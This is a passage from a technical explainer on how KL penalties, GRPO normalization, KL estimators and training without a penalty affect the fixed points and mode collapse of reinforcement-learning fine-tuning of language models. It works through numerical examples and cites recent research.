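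Language models face two further obstacles. First, a model makes many choices in a row. Cen and colleagues cite a result by Li and colleagues that ordinary softmax policy gradient can take time exponential in the number of states. For a language model, a state is the text so far, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Second, a model shares its weights across all responses. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) shows that natural policy gradient still converges at an exponential rate in a simple version of this setting, given conditions on the features and on coverage, but only up to an error that depends on what the policy class can represent. Cen and colleagues note that PPO can be viewed as a generalization of natural policy gradient, but in practice PPO takes ordinary optimizer steps on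 a neural network's shared weights, so their guarantee does not apply to it.

### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward under the current policy is small, whether the average reward is high or low. This is easy to prove for a policy with one parameter per response, because the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to the reward's average distance from its mean, which can't exceed the standard deviation. With a KL penalty, the same bound holds if the reward is replaced by the penalty-adjusted reward.

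At the start of training, the policy is usually the same as the reference, so the two rewards are the same. The policy can then be far from its target and have almost no gradient. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries and $\beta$ is 0.1. The Gibbs target would solve it 96% of the time, but the entries of the gradient add up to only 0.002, and a batch of eight samples contains no correct response 99.2% of the time.

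The same paper shows that PPO's expected gradient vanishes under the same condition. The Adam optimizer doesn't fix this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with varied rewards still dominate the update. A training curve can therefore go flat while the policy is at its target on some prompts and stuck near the reference on others.

### What each part of PPO does to the fixed point

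In reinforcement learning from human feedback, PPO usually subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward and treats it as a constant when differentiating. The expected update is then $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_\pi\nabla\log\pi]$, where $R_\pi$ is the adjusted reward. The full derivative of the objective has one more term, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi]$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The expected update is therefore the exact gradient, and the Gibbs target is a fixed point. At the target, every response has the same adjusted reward, so after subtracting an accurate baseline, the learning signal is zero for each sample, not only on average.

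PPO's baseline comes from a learned value model, which uses the text so far to predict the remaining adjusted reward. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the text so far leaves the expected gradient unchanged. PPO usually estimates advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which has a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the value model serves only as a baseline. At lower values, its predictions replace part of the observed reward. This reduces noise, but errors in the predictions then act like errors in the reward and can move the fixed point.

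PPO takes several steps on the same batch and clips the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities. Once a token's probability has changed by more than, say, 20% in the direction its advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the gradient. Clipping does not move the fixed point, because it has no effect at the first step on each batch, where the ratio is 1, and exact advantages are zero at the Gibbs target. It does slow progress towards that point, especially for rare tokens, since 20% of a probability of 0.001 is only 0.0002. Clipping also does not replace the KL penalty. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that clipping alone does not put a hard bound on how far an update changes the log odds between two responses.

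The effect of normalizing advantages depends on whether the KL penalty is included first. If it is, dividing by the standard deviation scales the reward and penalty by the same factor, so a zero gradient stays zero. Close to the target, however, the true advantages shrink towards zero, and normalization scales the remainder, mostly value-model errors, back up to unit standard deviation. The policy then keeps fluctuating unless the learning rate falls.

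Dividing only the reward by a number $s$, before subtracting the penalty, is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $s$, so it changes the Gibbs target. Capping high rewards erases the differences above the cap, and changing $\beta$ cannot restore them.

Some implementations also adjust $\beta$ during training, raising it when the measured KL divergence is above a chosen value and lowering it when the divergence is below. $\beta$ settles where the divergence equals the chosen value. The fixed point is the Gibbs target for that settled $\beta$, regardless of the initial $\beta$, so a test of whether the run reached its target should use the $\beta$ at which it settled. The table gives the fixed points for the three-response example, with the gap measured against the original objective at $\beta=1$.

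| Change to the algorithm | Fixed point | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None, or any scaling of the whole adjusted signal | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0 |
| Reward divided by 0.781, its standard deviation under the reference | 0.120, 0.259, 0.621 | 0.021 |
| Reward capped at 1 | 0.269, 0.439, 0.292 | 0.115 |
| $\beta$ adjusted until the KL divergence is 1 nat (final $\beta$ about 0.46) | 0.027, 0.142, 0.831 | 0.222 |

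Developers also make a less visible change, clipping the log ratio inside the penalty, because a few extreme samples can destabilize training. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove bounds in which clipping reduces sampling noise but causes a mismatch with the intended objective that more data does not remove. If the log ratio in the example is limited to the range from −1 to 1, every policy that gives the second response probability 0.3 and the first at most 0.156 has a clipped adjusted reward of exactly 1 for all three responses. Training could stop at (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) or continue to (0, 0.3, 0.7), because the penalty stops changing once a response's log ratio passes either limit.

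Standard PPO, with the KL penalty in the reward and an accurate value model, has the KL-regularized optimum as its fixed point. If a policy trained with PPO and this penalty measurably differs from that optimum, the cause is the path training took, errors in the value model, or a policy class that can't represent the optimum.

### GRPO divides only the reward

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The penalty is a separate term that GRPO does not divide. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, conclude that for large groups the effective penalty strength is $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, prove a matching result for GRPO without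 clipping and with the intended penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If we solve each round exactly, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)-\mu_t}{\beta\,\sigma_t}\right)$$

with $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the previous policy. As the policy concentrates on good responses, $\sigma$ falls and the penalty weakens, so the policy concentrates further.

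This feedback can run away. For right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a fixed point has to satisfy

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Suppose the reference policy is right half the time. At $\beta=2$ the equation has two solutions, 0.765 and 0.986. Repeated rounds from the reference converge to the lower one, which is above the Gibbs target of 0.622. Below a $\beta$ of about 1.51 there is no solution. At $\beta=1$, successive rounds give success rates of 0.881, 0.956, 0.993 and 0.99999, although the Gibbs target is 0.731. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which restores a solution, but even with a constant as large as 0.1, the fixed point at $\beta=1$ is 0.9999.

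Real groups are small, which limits the effect much more. If $k$ of the other $G-1$ responses are correct, a correct response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k-1)/(k+1)}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. The difference between the two, averaged over $k$ and divided by $\beta$, is the shift in log odds at the fixed point. For $G=2$ the difference is always 1, so with the intended KL penalty, GRPO's fixed point for right-or-wrong rewards is exactly the Gibbs target. This agrees with Vojnovic and Yun's formula for this case. For $G=8$ the difference is between 1.77 and 2.65 at every success rate, and GRPO behaves as if $\beta$ were between 38% and 56% of its stated value. The difference is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$, so the runaway happens only with very large groups. But raising $G$ to reduce noise also weakens the penalty.

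GRPO as published uses a different penalty, which in effect measures $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, for reasons the next part derives. Vojnovic and Yun show that with this penalty and large groups there is a fixed point at every $\beta$:

$$p=\frac{2\beta^2p_{\mathrm{ref}}+1+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2p_{\mathrm{ref}}(1-p_{\mathrm{ref}})}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

The success rate at GRPO's fixed point is at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ whenever the reference policy has a nonzero chance of being correct. They cite 0.04 as the default $\beta$ in TRL, a widely used training library, which gives a success rate of at least 99.8%. The Gibbs target depends much more on the reference policy. At $\beta=0.04$ it multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, so a problem that the reference policy solves once in a trillion tries would have a target success rate of only 7%. No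 training run would sample a correct response to such a problem, so in practice GRPO would not reach its fixed point there.

In every version above, the fixed point is the reference policy times a function of the reward, so responses with the same reward, such as two correct solutions, keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. If GRPO makes one correct solution more likely at the expense of another, the normalization does not explain it.

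Some later variants of GRPO subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun show that this multiplies the reward by $1-1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, because each response is part of its own baseline. With the intended KL penalty, the fixed point is then the Gibbs target for a $\beta$ that is larger by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, or 8/7 for groups of eight.

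Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with Dr. GRPO, one of these variants. They compared three settings in which the reward difference between correct and incorrect responses, divided by $\beta$, was 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Higher ratios made accuracy level off earlier, and lower ones gave lower final accuracy. But all three settings have practically the same Gibbs target, the filtered model, because even a ratio of 200 multiplies the odds of a correct response by about $10^{87}$. The differences in accuracy must therefore come from the path training took, which fits the authors' caution that updates with normalized advantages and ratio clipping need not match the idealized target.

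### The penalty as a term in the loss

GRPO also moved the penalty out of the reward and into the loss, where automatic differentiation acts on it. Computing the exact KL divergence would require a sum over all responses, so implementations use estimates from samples. Write $w=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled response. The three common estimators are

$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w$$

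The expected values of $k_1$ and $k_3$ under the policy both equal $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while that of $k_2$ only approximates it. Developers often prefer $k_3$ because it varies less than $k_1$ and is never negative.

Having the right average value does not guarantee the right gradient. Automatic differentiation treats the samples as given, so it computes the average of $\nabla k$ and leaves out the effect of the policy on which responses appear. For $k_1$ the result is

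$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_1]=\sum_y\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0$$

So $k_1$ in the loss adds noise and no penalty at all. For $k_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_2]=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

which is the intended gradient, even though the value of $k_2$ is biased. For $k_3$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_3]=-\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

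This is the gradient of the forward KL, with the reference as the target. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) tabulates the same three results.

The $k_3$ penalty therefore has a different optimum. Setting the derivative of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ to zero, with a constant $\Lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one, gives $r(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)=\Lambda$, and hence

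$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and shows that exactly one $\Lambda$ above the highest reward works for each $\beta$. In the three-response example, $\Lambda$ is 2.353 and the optimum is (0.212, 0.222, 0.566). This optimum gives more probability to the best and worst responses than the Gibbs target does, and less to the middle one. Its optimality gap is only 0.013 at $\beta=1$, but the two distributions differ more as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta=0.01$, the formula still gives the worst response a probability of 0.0025, while the Gibbs target gives it about $10^{-87}$. An adjusted-reward test on a model trained this way should check whether $r+\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ is constant, because the model would fail a test based on the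 usual formula even at its own optimum.

Implementations usually apply the estimator to each token and sum the results, which changes the fixed point again. Zhang and Ba show that the gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses penalizes each token for its own log ratio and those of all later tokens, whereas a token-level loss penalizes it only for its own. The token-level loss therefore doesn't penalize an early token for leading to text where the model must depart far from the reference. This changes the fixed point in the version of the example where the first response is the token A and the other two start with B and continue with C or D. For $k_2$, the probabilities of C and D after B are the same as in the Gibbs target, but the probability of starting with B rises from 0.821 to 0.838. The table gives the fixed points at $\beta=1$.

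| Estimator in the loss | Expected gradient on whole responses | Fixed point, whole responses | Fixed point, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Zero | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| $k_2$ | $\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.162, 0.298, 0.540 |
| $k_3$ | $\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | 0.212, 0.222, 0.566 | 0.220, 0.287, 0.493 |

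All this assumes that the samples come from the current policy. When training reuses a batch from an older policy, each sample must be weighted by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO omits this weight from its penalty, and gives a corrected version. The correction matters even for samples from the current policy. Their weight equals 1, but its derivative is not zero, and differentiating the weighted $k_3$ gives the gradient of the intended $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

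Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, shows that when an update computes probability ratios against one policy but draws its data from another, the optimum shifts towards responses that are common in the data. If the data in the three-response example come from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) instead of the reference, and the advantages are the rewards minus 0.7, the optimum moves from the Gibbs target to (0.095, 0.276, 0.629). Liu removes this bias by learning a normalizing factor along with the policy.

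### Experiments with the estimators

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the KL estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$, each in the reward and in the loss. They first used a small model of binary sequences for which they could calculate the exact gradient, and estimated it 200 times, using 1,000 sequences each time. Only $k_1$ in the reward had low bias, and $k_3$ in the reward had the most bias.

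Shah and colleagues then trained the open language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set. They used five fresh samples per problem and $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In theory, $k_1$ in the loss should behave like no penalty. Some runs did match training without a penalty, but the Llama model became unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. They attributed the instability to the added noise.

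With $k_3$ in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. Shah and colleagues suggest high bias and variance as the cause, and their own formula for the gradient allows a more specific diagnosis. For whole responses, the update follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The last term has the wrong sign and grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that the reference can produce approaches zero, so this objective has no maximum. When a response becomes rarer under the policy than under the reference, its large $k_3$ lowers its adjusted reward, which makes it rarer still. The collapse here follows from the formula, so better optimization would speed it up.

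The two remaining configurations, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, trained stably. After 250 steps at $\beta=0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward outperformed $k_3$ in the loss. The average relative improvement for the Qwen model was 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For the Llama model it was 15.94% and 3.65%. In another comparison, at $\beta=0.1$, Shah and colleagues put the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient for both $k_1$ and $k_3$. Both versions outperformed $k_3$ in the loss alone, so a correct gradient seems to matter more than the choice of estimator.

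Having the Gibbs target as their optimum can't explain much of why the models with the correct gradient did better. With right-or-wrong rewards and $\beta=0.05$, the $k_3$ optimum gives wrong answers less than 5% of the probability on any problem that the reference can solve. Neither optimum would hold accuracy on the training problems much below 100%. The advantage more likely comes from the path that training takes or from how training generalizes to other questions. Shah and colleagues also found that the $k_3$ models stayed closer to the reference in forward KL and that the $k_1$ models had lower entropy. Both differences are in the direction the two formulas predict, although Shah and colleagues say that they do not directly explain the gap in performance.

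In these on-policy experiments, a weaker penalty gave higher accuracy, and on a code-reasoning task the run with no penalty did best. The penalty was more useful when the samples came from outdated copies of the model. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on an arithmetic puzzle, with $\beta=0.005$. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. None of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient when the samples are outdated.

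Zhang and Ba instead recommend a token-level penalty in the loss for reasoning models, whose responses are long, though they concede that a penalty on whole responses looks more correct for the stated objective. With an unbiased token-level estimator and a reference that slowly follows the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. That comparison changes both the reference and the estimator, so it does not isolate the effect of the token-level penalty. Both groups chose their methods by accuracy, and neither measured how far its trained policies were from the optimum of the objective it had implemented.

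## Training without a KL penalty: implicit regularization

Many developers of reasoning models now set $\beta$ to zero. DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO from 2025, dropped the KL penalty, and *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training lists later recipes that do the same. GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 use no reference policy. TMax's developers, who trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so their final recipe uses $\beta=0$. These recipes still limit how far the model drifts from the policy that generated the latest samples. But that policy is updated along with the model, so no explicit term ties the model to its starting point.

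Without the penalty, the objective no longer has a unique optimum. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, every distribution over correct responses gets the maximum score, whether it always gives one solution or spreads over thousands. The training procedure then determines which of these distributions the model reaches. Researchers call a bias that comes from the procedure rather than the objective *implicit regularization*. If the procedure is biased toward Gibbs distributions, training without a penalty still ends at a Gibbs target, for some value of $\beta$ that nobody chose.

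### Mirror ascent and early stopping

There is one well-known procedure for which this is exactly true. In mirror ascent, each round maximizes the expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the *current* policy. The solution is the usual formula with the current policy as the reference, so each round multiplies the policy by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\propto\pi_k(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\eta\, r(y)}$$

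The total step after $k$ rounds is $t=k\eta$. The policy at that point is the Gibbs target with $\beta=1/t$, so stopping early has exactly the same effect as a penalty. Zhang and Zhang's result on replacing the reference between rounds follows from the same calculation.

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a continuous-time version for natural policy gradient in problems with many successive choices. At time $t$, the policy is the exact optimum of the regularized objective with penalty strength $1/t$. As $t$ grows, the policy converges to whichever optimal policy is closest in KL to the starting policy. When each choice is a whole response and the reward is right-or-wrong, that limit is the filtered model.

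This works token by token for a language model because natural gradient flow changes the log probability of each token at a rate equal to its advantage. The advantages along a complete response add up to the response's reward minus the current average reward, so the log probability of the whole response changes as it would if the response were a single choice. The steps have to be small because the advantages change as the policy does. In the B-then-C-or-D version of the example, a single token-level step of size 1 misses the target, as Zhang's result on ordinary advantages implies. Two steps of size 0.5, with the advantages recomputed in between, give (0.188, 0.289, 0.523), which is about half as far from the target as the result of the single step.

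Even in this favourable case, different prompts can end at different values of $\beta$. Suppose we divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the reward, as GRPO does, and follow natural gradient flow. In the time that accuracy on one prompt rises from 50% to 90%, accuracy on another rises from 1% to 29%. The policy is then the Gibbs target for $\beta=0.46$ on the first prompt and for $\beta=0.27$ on the second, so no penalized objective with a single $\beta$ has both as its optimum.

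### Softmax gradients favour the likelier answer

With one parameter per response, ordinary gradient ascent changes each parameter at a rate equal to the response's advantage times $\pi(y)$, the factor that natural gradient removes. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) identifies this factor as the difference between softmax policy gradient and the replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection that matches natural gradient when there is only one decision to make.

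Let two correct responses have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $\alpha$ be the accuracy, the total probability of correct responses. Both have the advantage $1-\alpha$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=(p_1-p_2)(1-\alpha)$$

Under natural gradient, the right-hand side would be zero. Here it is positive whenever the first response is more likely than the second, so the first response's probability grows relative to the second's even though both have the same reward.

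We can solve exactly the case of a prompt with two correct answers, with initial probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.5. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_w$ be the exponentials of the three parameters, starting at these probabilities. The flow keeps $1/x_1-1/x_2$ at −7.5 and the product $x_1x_2x_w$ at 0.02, so the accuracy determines all three values.

| Accuracy | Softmax flow, correct answers | Ratio | KL from start | Gibbs target, correct answers | Ratio | KL from start |
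|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.400, 0.100 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.400, 0.100 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.644, 0.106 | 6.1 | 0.140 | 0.600, 0.150 | 4.0 | 0.131 |
| 90% | 0.816, 0.084 | 9.8 | 0.407 | 0.720, 0.180 | 4.0 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 0.958, 0.032 | 29.9 | 0.761 | 0.792, 0.198 | 4.0 | 0.637 |

The less likely correct answer gains a little probability at first, then loses most of it. This can't happen under a Gibbs target with right-or-wrong rewards, because every correct response is at least as likely under the target as under the reference. Stopping early limits the departure from the Gibbs target but doesn't prevent it, because the ratio of the likelier correct answer's probability to the less likely one's starts to grow at once. If training continues forever, the likelier answer's probability approaches 1.

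*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same outcome for GRPO with exact gradients. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of the flow on a prompt but not the sequence of policies it passes through, so the table applies to GRPO too. The paper contrasts this with "GRPO with KL regularization", under which the ratios stay fixed. That version uses the KL divergence from the current policy at each step, so it is mirror ascent and not a penalty towards a fixed reference. The paper's experiments trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python and tested how errors in the checker affect accuracy, but did not test the prediction about competing correct solutions.

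### Whether expected reward itself causes collapse

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) make the stronger claim that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularization or optimization algorithm. Their theorem extends the softmax formula above to unequal rewards. The log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate $p_1A_1-p_2A_2$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the advantages.

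The theorem is correct for softmax gradient flow, but it does not support the claim about every algorithm. Mirror ascent, for example, maximizes the same expected reward but never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded outcomes. The paper's abstract also describes the log ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward, but that holds for natural gradient, which keeps the ratio between equally rewarded outcomes constant. Expected reward permits collapse because it is the same however probability is divided among correct answers, and the factor $\pi(y)$ in the softmax update causes the collapse.

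Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the sampled group. With exact probabilities, this cancels the factor, and the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example that would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), which discards the reference policy's 4:1 preference, so it is not a Gibbs distribution either. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have a known, finite list of valid answers. GRPO recovered 16.0% of the valid answers in causal inference, 31.6% in 3D reconstruction and 9.5% in a task on Boolean programs. The correction raised these figures to 43.9%, 90.0% and 60.7%. All the runs had a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. The correction clearly improves coverage, but it would also do so if small samples caused the low coverage, so the gains don't show that the objective is the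 cause.

### Which case real networks resemble

Developers train language models with ordinary gradients, usually through the Adam optimizer, on responses that the model samples. Each response therefore contributes to the update in proportion to how often it appears, which produces the factor $\pi(y)$. Following the natural gradient of a table of responses would require dividing each sampled response's contribution by its probability. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill et al., 2022) shows that this division cancels out of the softmax update but not the replicator-style one, which therefore has higher variance. For a response several hundred tokens long, the divisor could be $10^{-100}$, making the method unusable on whole responses.

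In a network, unlike a table, responses share weights, so an update to one response also changes the scores of others. Suppose an update that raises the score of one correct answer by 1 also raises the other's by $c$, and that updates to either correct answer affect the wrong answer equally. The log ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities then changes at the rate $(1-c)(p_1-p_2)(1-\alpha)$. In this symmetric case, sharing weights slows the divergence but doesn't reverse it. For example, if the two solutions share most of their reasoning and $c$ is 0.9, the likelier one pulls ahead only a tenth as fast as it would in a table.

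Repeated steps on the same batch also bring PPO and GRPO somewhat closer to mirror ascent. Clipping stops each rewarded token at about the same multiple of its old probability, so the probabilities of correct responses in the batch can rise by similar factors. The steps don't directly change the probabilities of responses outside the batch. In the example, the likelier answer appears in 98% of batches of eight and the less likely one in only 57%, so the likelier answer still gains more on average. In toy experiments, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, 2026) found that finite sampling separates even two groups of solutions that start equal.

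The same paper has some of the more telling evidence from language models. For each problem in the MATH training set, Li and colleagues drew 128 responses from the starting model, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and stored a varied selection of the correct ones. During GRPO training, they added a supervised loss on a stored solution only when it had become less likely than under the starting model. If the trained model were at a Gibbs target for right-or-wrong rewards, no correct solution would be less likely than at the start, so this loss would never apply. They report that the loss substantially reduced forgetting of correct solutions, which implies that ordinary training had made some of them less likely.

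Lochab and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with no KL penalty ($\beta=0$). Adding a term that favours under-represented correct solutions raised the diversity of equations within the correct responses by up to 45%. Removing the penalty probably doesn't fully explain the loss of diversity, since *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training lowers the chance of solving a problem in several tries whether it uses GRPO without a penalty, DAPO, or a reverse-KL penalty.

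*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also describes training as favouring correct responses that were already likely under the base model. It proves that a correct response gains probability in proportion to its base probability, but this leaves the ratios between correct responses unchanged, as the Gibbs target does. The distortion comes from a second effect it argues for, that likelier responses are more likely to be sampled and reinforced.

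The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that real networks probably resemble the softmax case more than mirror ascent, with weight sharing limiting the softmax effect by an unknown amount. A direct test would sample several correct solutions to the same problem from the starting model and track the log odds between them as accuracy rises.

### On-policy training and small KL divergence

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy training, which uses samples from the current model, finds solutions close in KL to the starting model even without a KL penalty. The paper studies forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task.

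The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. For the language model, they used the Dr. GRPO loss and groups of 64 samples. The comparison models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, for which DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. Across dozens of models with different settings, reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and coding. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting.

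The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, measured on the new task's prompts. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models. In a small image classifier that Shenfeld and colleagues could train to convergence, it explained 96%, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ explained 93%.

They also separated the effect of on-policy samples from that of learning from mistakes. On the chemistry task, an on-policy method that trained only on correct samples behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that used both correct and incorrect examples behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The difference in behavior therefore came from the source of the samples, not from the negative examples.

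The image classifier gives the clearest evidence on whether reinforcement learning finds the *closest* solution. Its task was to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so each image had five correct labels. The starting model had learned from labels drawn uniformly from those five. One supervised run instead labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, which is about $\log 5=1.6$ nats from a uniform choice, so it is easy to stay closer than that. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained another supervised model on the correct distribution closest to the starting model, which is the filtered model. This new supervised model forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. If KL divergence determines forgetting, as they argue, then reinforcement learning did not reach the closest solution.

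Their theorem nevertheless states that policy gradient converges to the closest optimal policy that the model can represent. The proof treats training as repeatedly conditioning the current policy on being correct and then fitting the model to the result. It assumes that the policy class is an exponential family and that the fitting errors, if any, have a finite sum over all rounds. With one parameter per response, a single exact fit would take the policy in the example to (0.8, 0.2, 0).

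Ordinary gradient steps do not meet this condition. The error of each fit is at least the remaining probability of a wrong answer. Mei and colleagues showed that for softmax policy gradient this probability falls no faster than in proportion to $1/t$, so the errors have an infinite sum. This is why the example can end at (1, 0, 0), which is 0.916 nats from the start, even though the closest solution is 0.693 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that neural networks are not in general exponential families, which may prevent exact convergence.

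### Small KL divergence and Gibbs shape

*RL's Razor* and the softmax calculation are compatible, because a policy can stay close to the reference without having the shape of a Gibbs target. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which studies on-policy self-distillation, gives a formula that separates the two properties. Let the reference policy's accuracy be $\alpha_0$ and the trained policy's be $\alpha$, and let the superscripts + and − mean conditioning on a correct or a wrong response. Then

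$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{\alpha_0}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha_0}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^+)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^-)$$

The two logarithmic terms depend only on the accuracies, so they are the same for every policy with accuracy $\alpha$. The other two terms are zero exactly when training has kept the reference's proportions among correct responses and among wrong ones. For $\alpha$ above $\alpha_0$, the policy is then the Gibbs target for some $\beta$. If the two terms are not both zero, their sum is the policy's reverse KL to the Gibbs target with the same accuracy.

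In the softmax example at 99% accuracy, the unavoidable part of the divergence is 0.637 nats and the excess is only 0.124, although the ratio between the correct answers has grown from 4:1 to 30:1. Even complete collapse onto the likelier correct answer would add only 0.223 nats to the filtered model's divergence. A large divergence, in turn, doesn't imply that the proportions among correct answers have changed. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million tries, the filtered model is 13.8 nats away and still has a perfect Gibbs shape. Lambert shows the KL curve of an OLMo-2-7B run with $\beta=0$, which rises and then fluctuates over about a million episodes. Such a curve doesn't show how much of the divergence came from improving accuracy and how much from favouring some correct responses over others.

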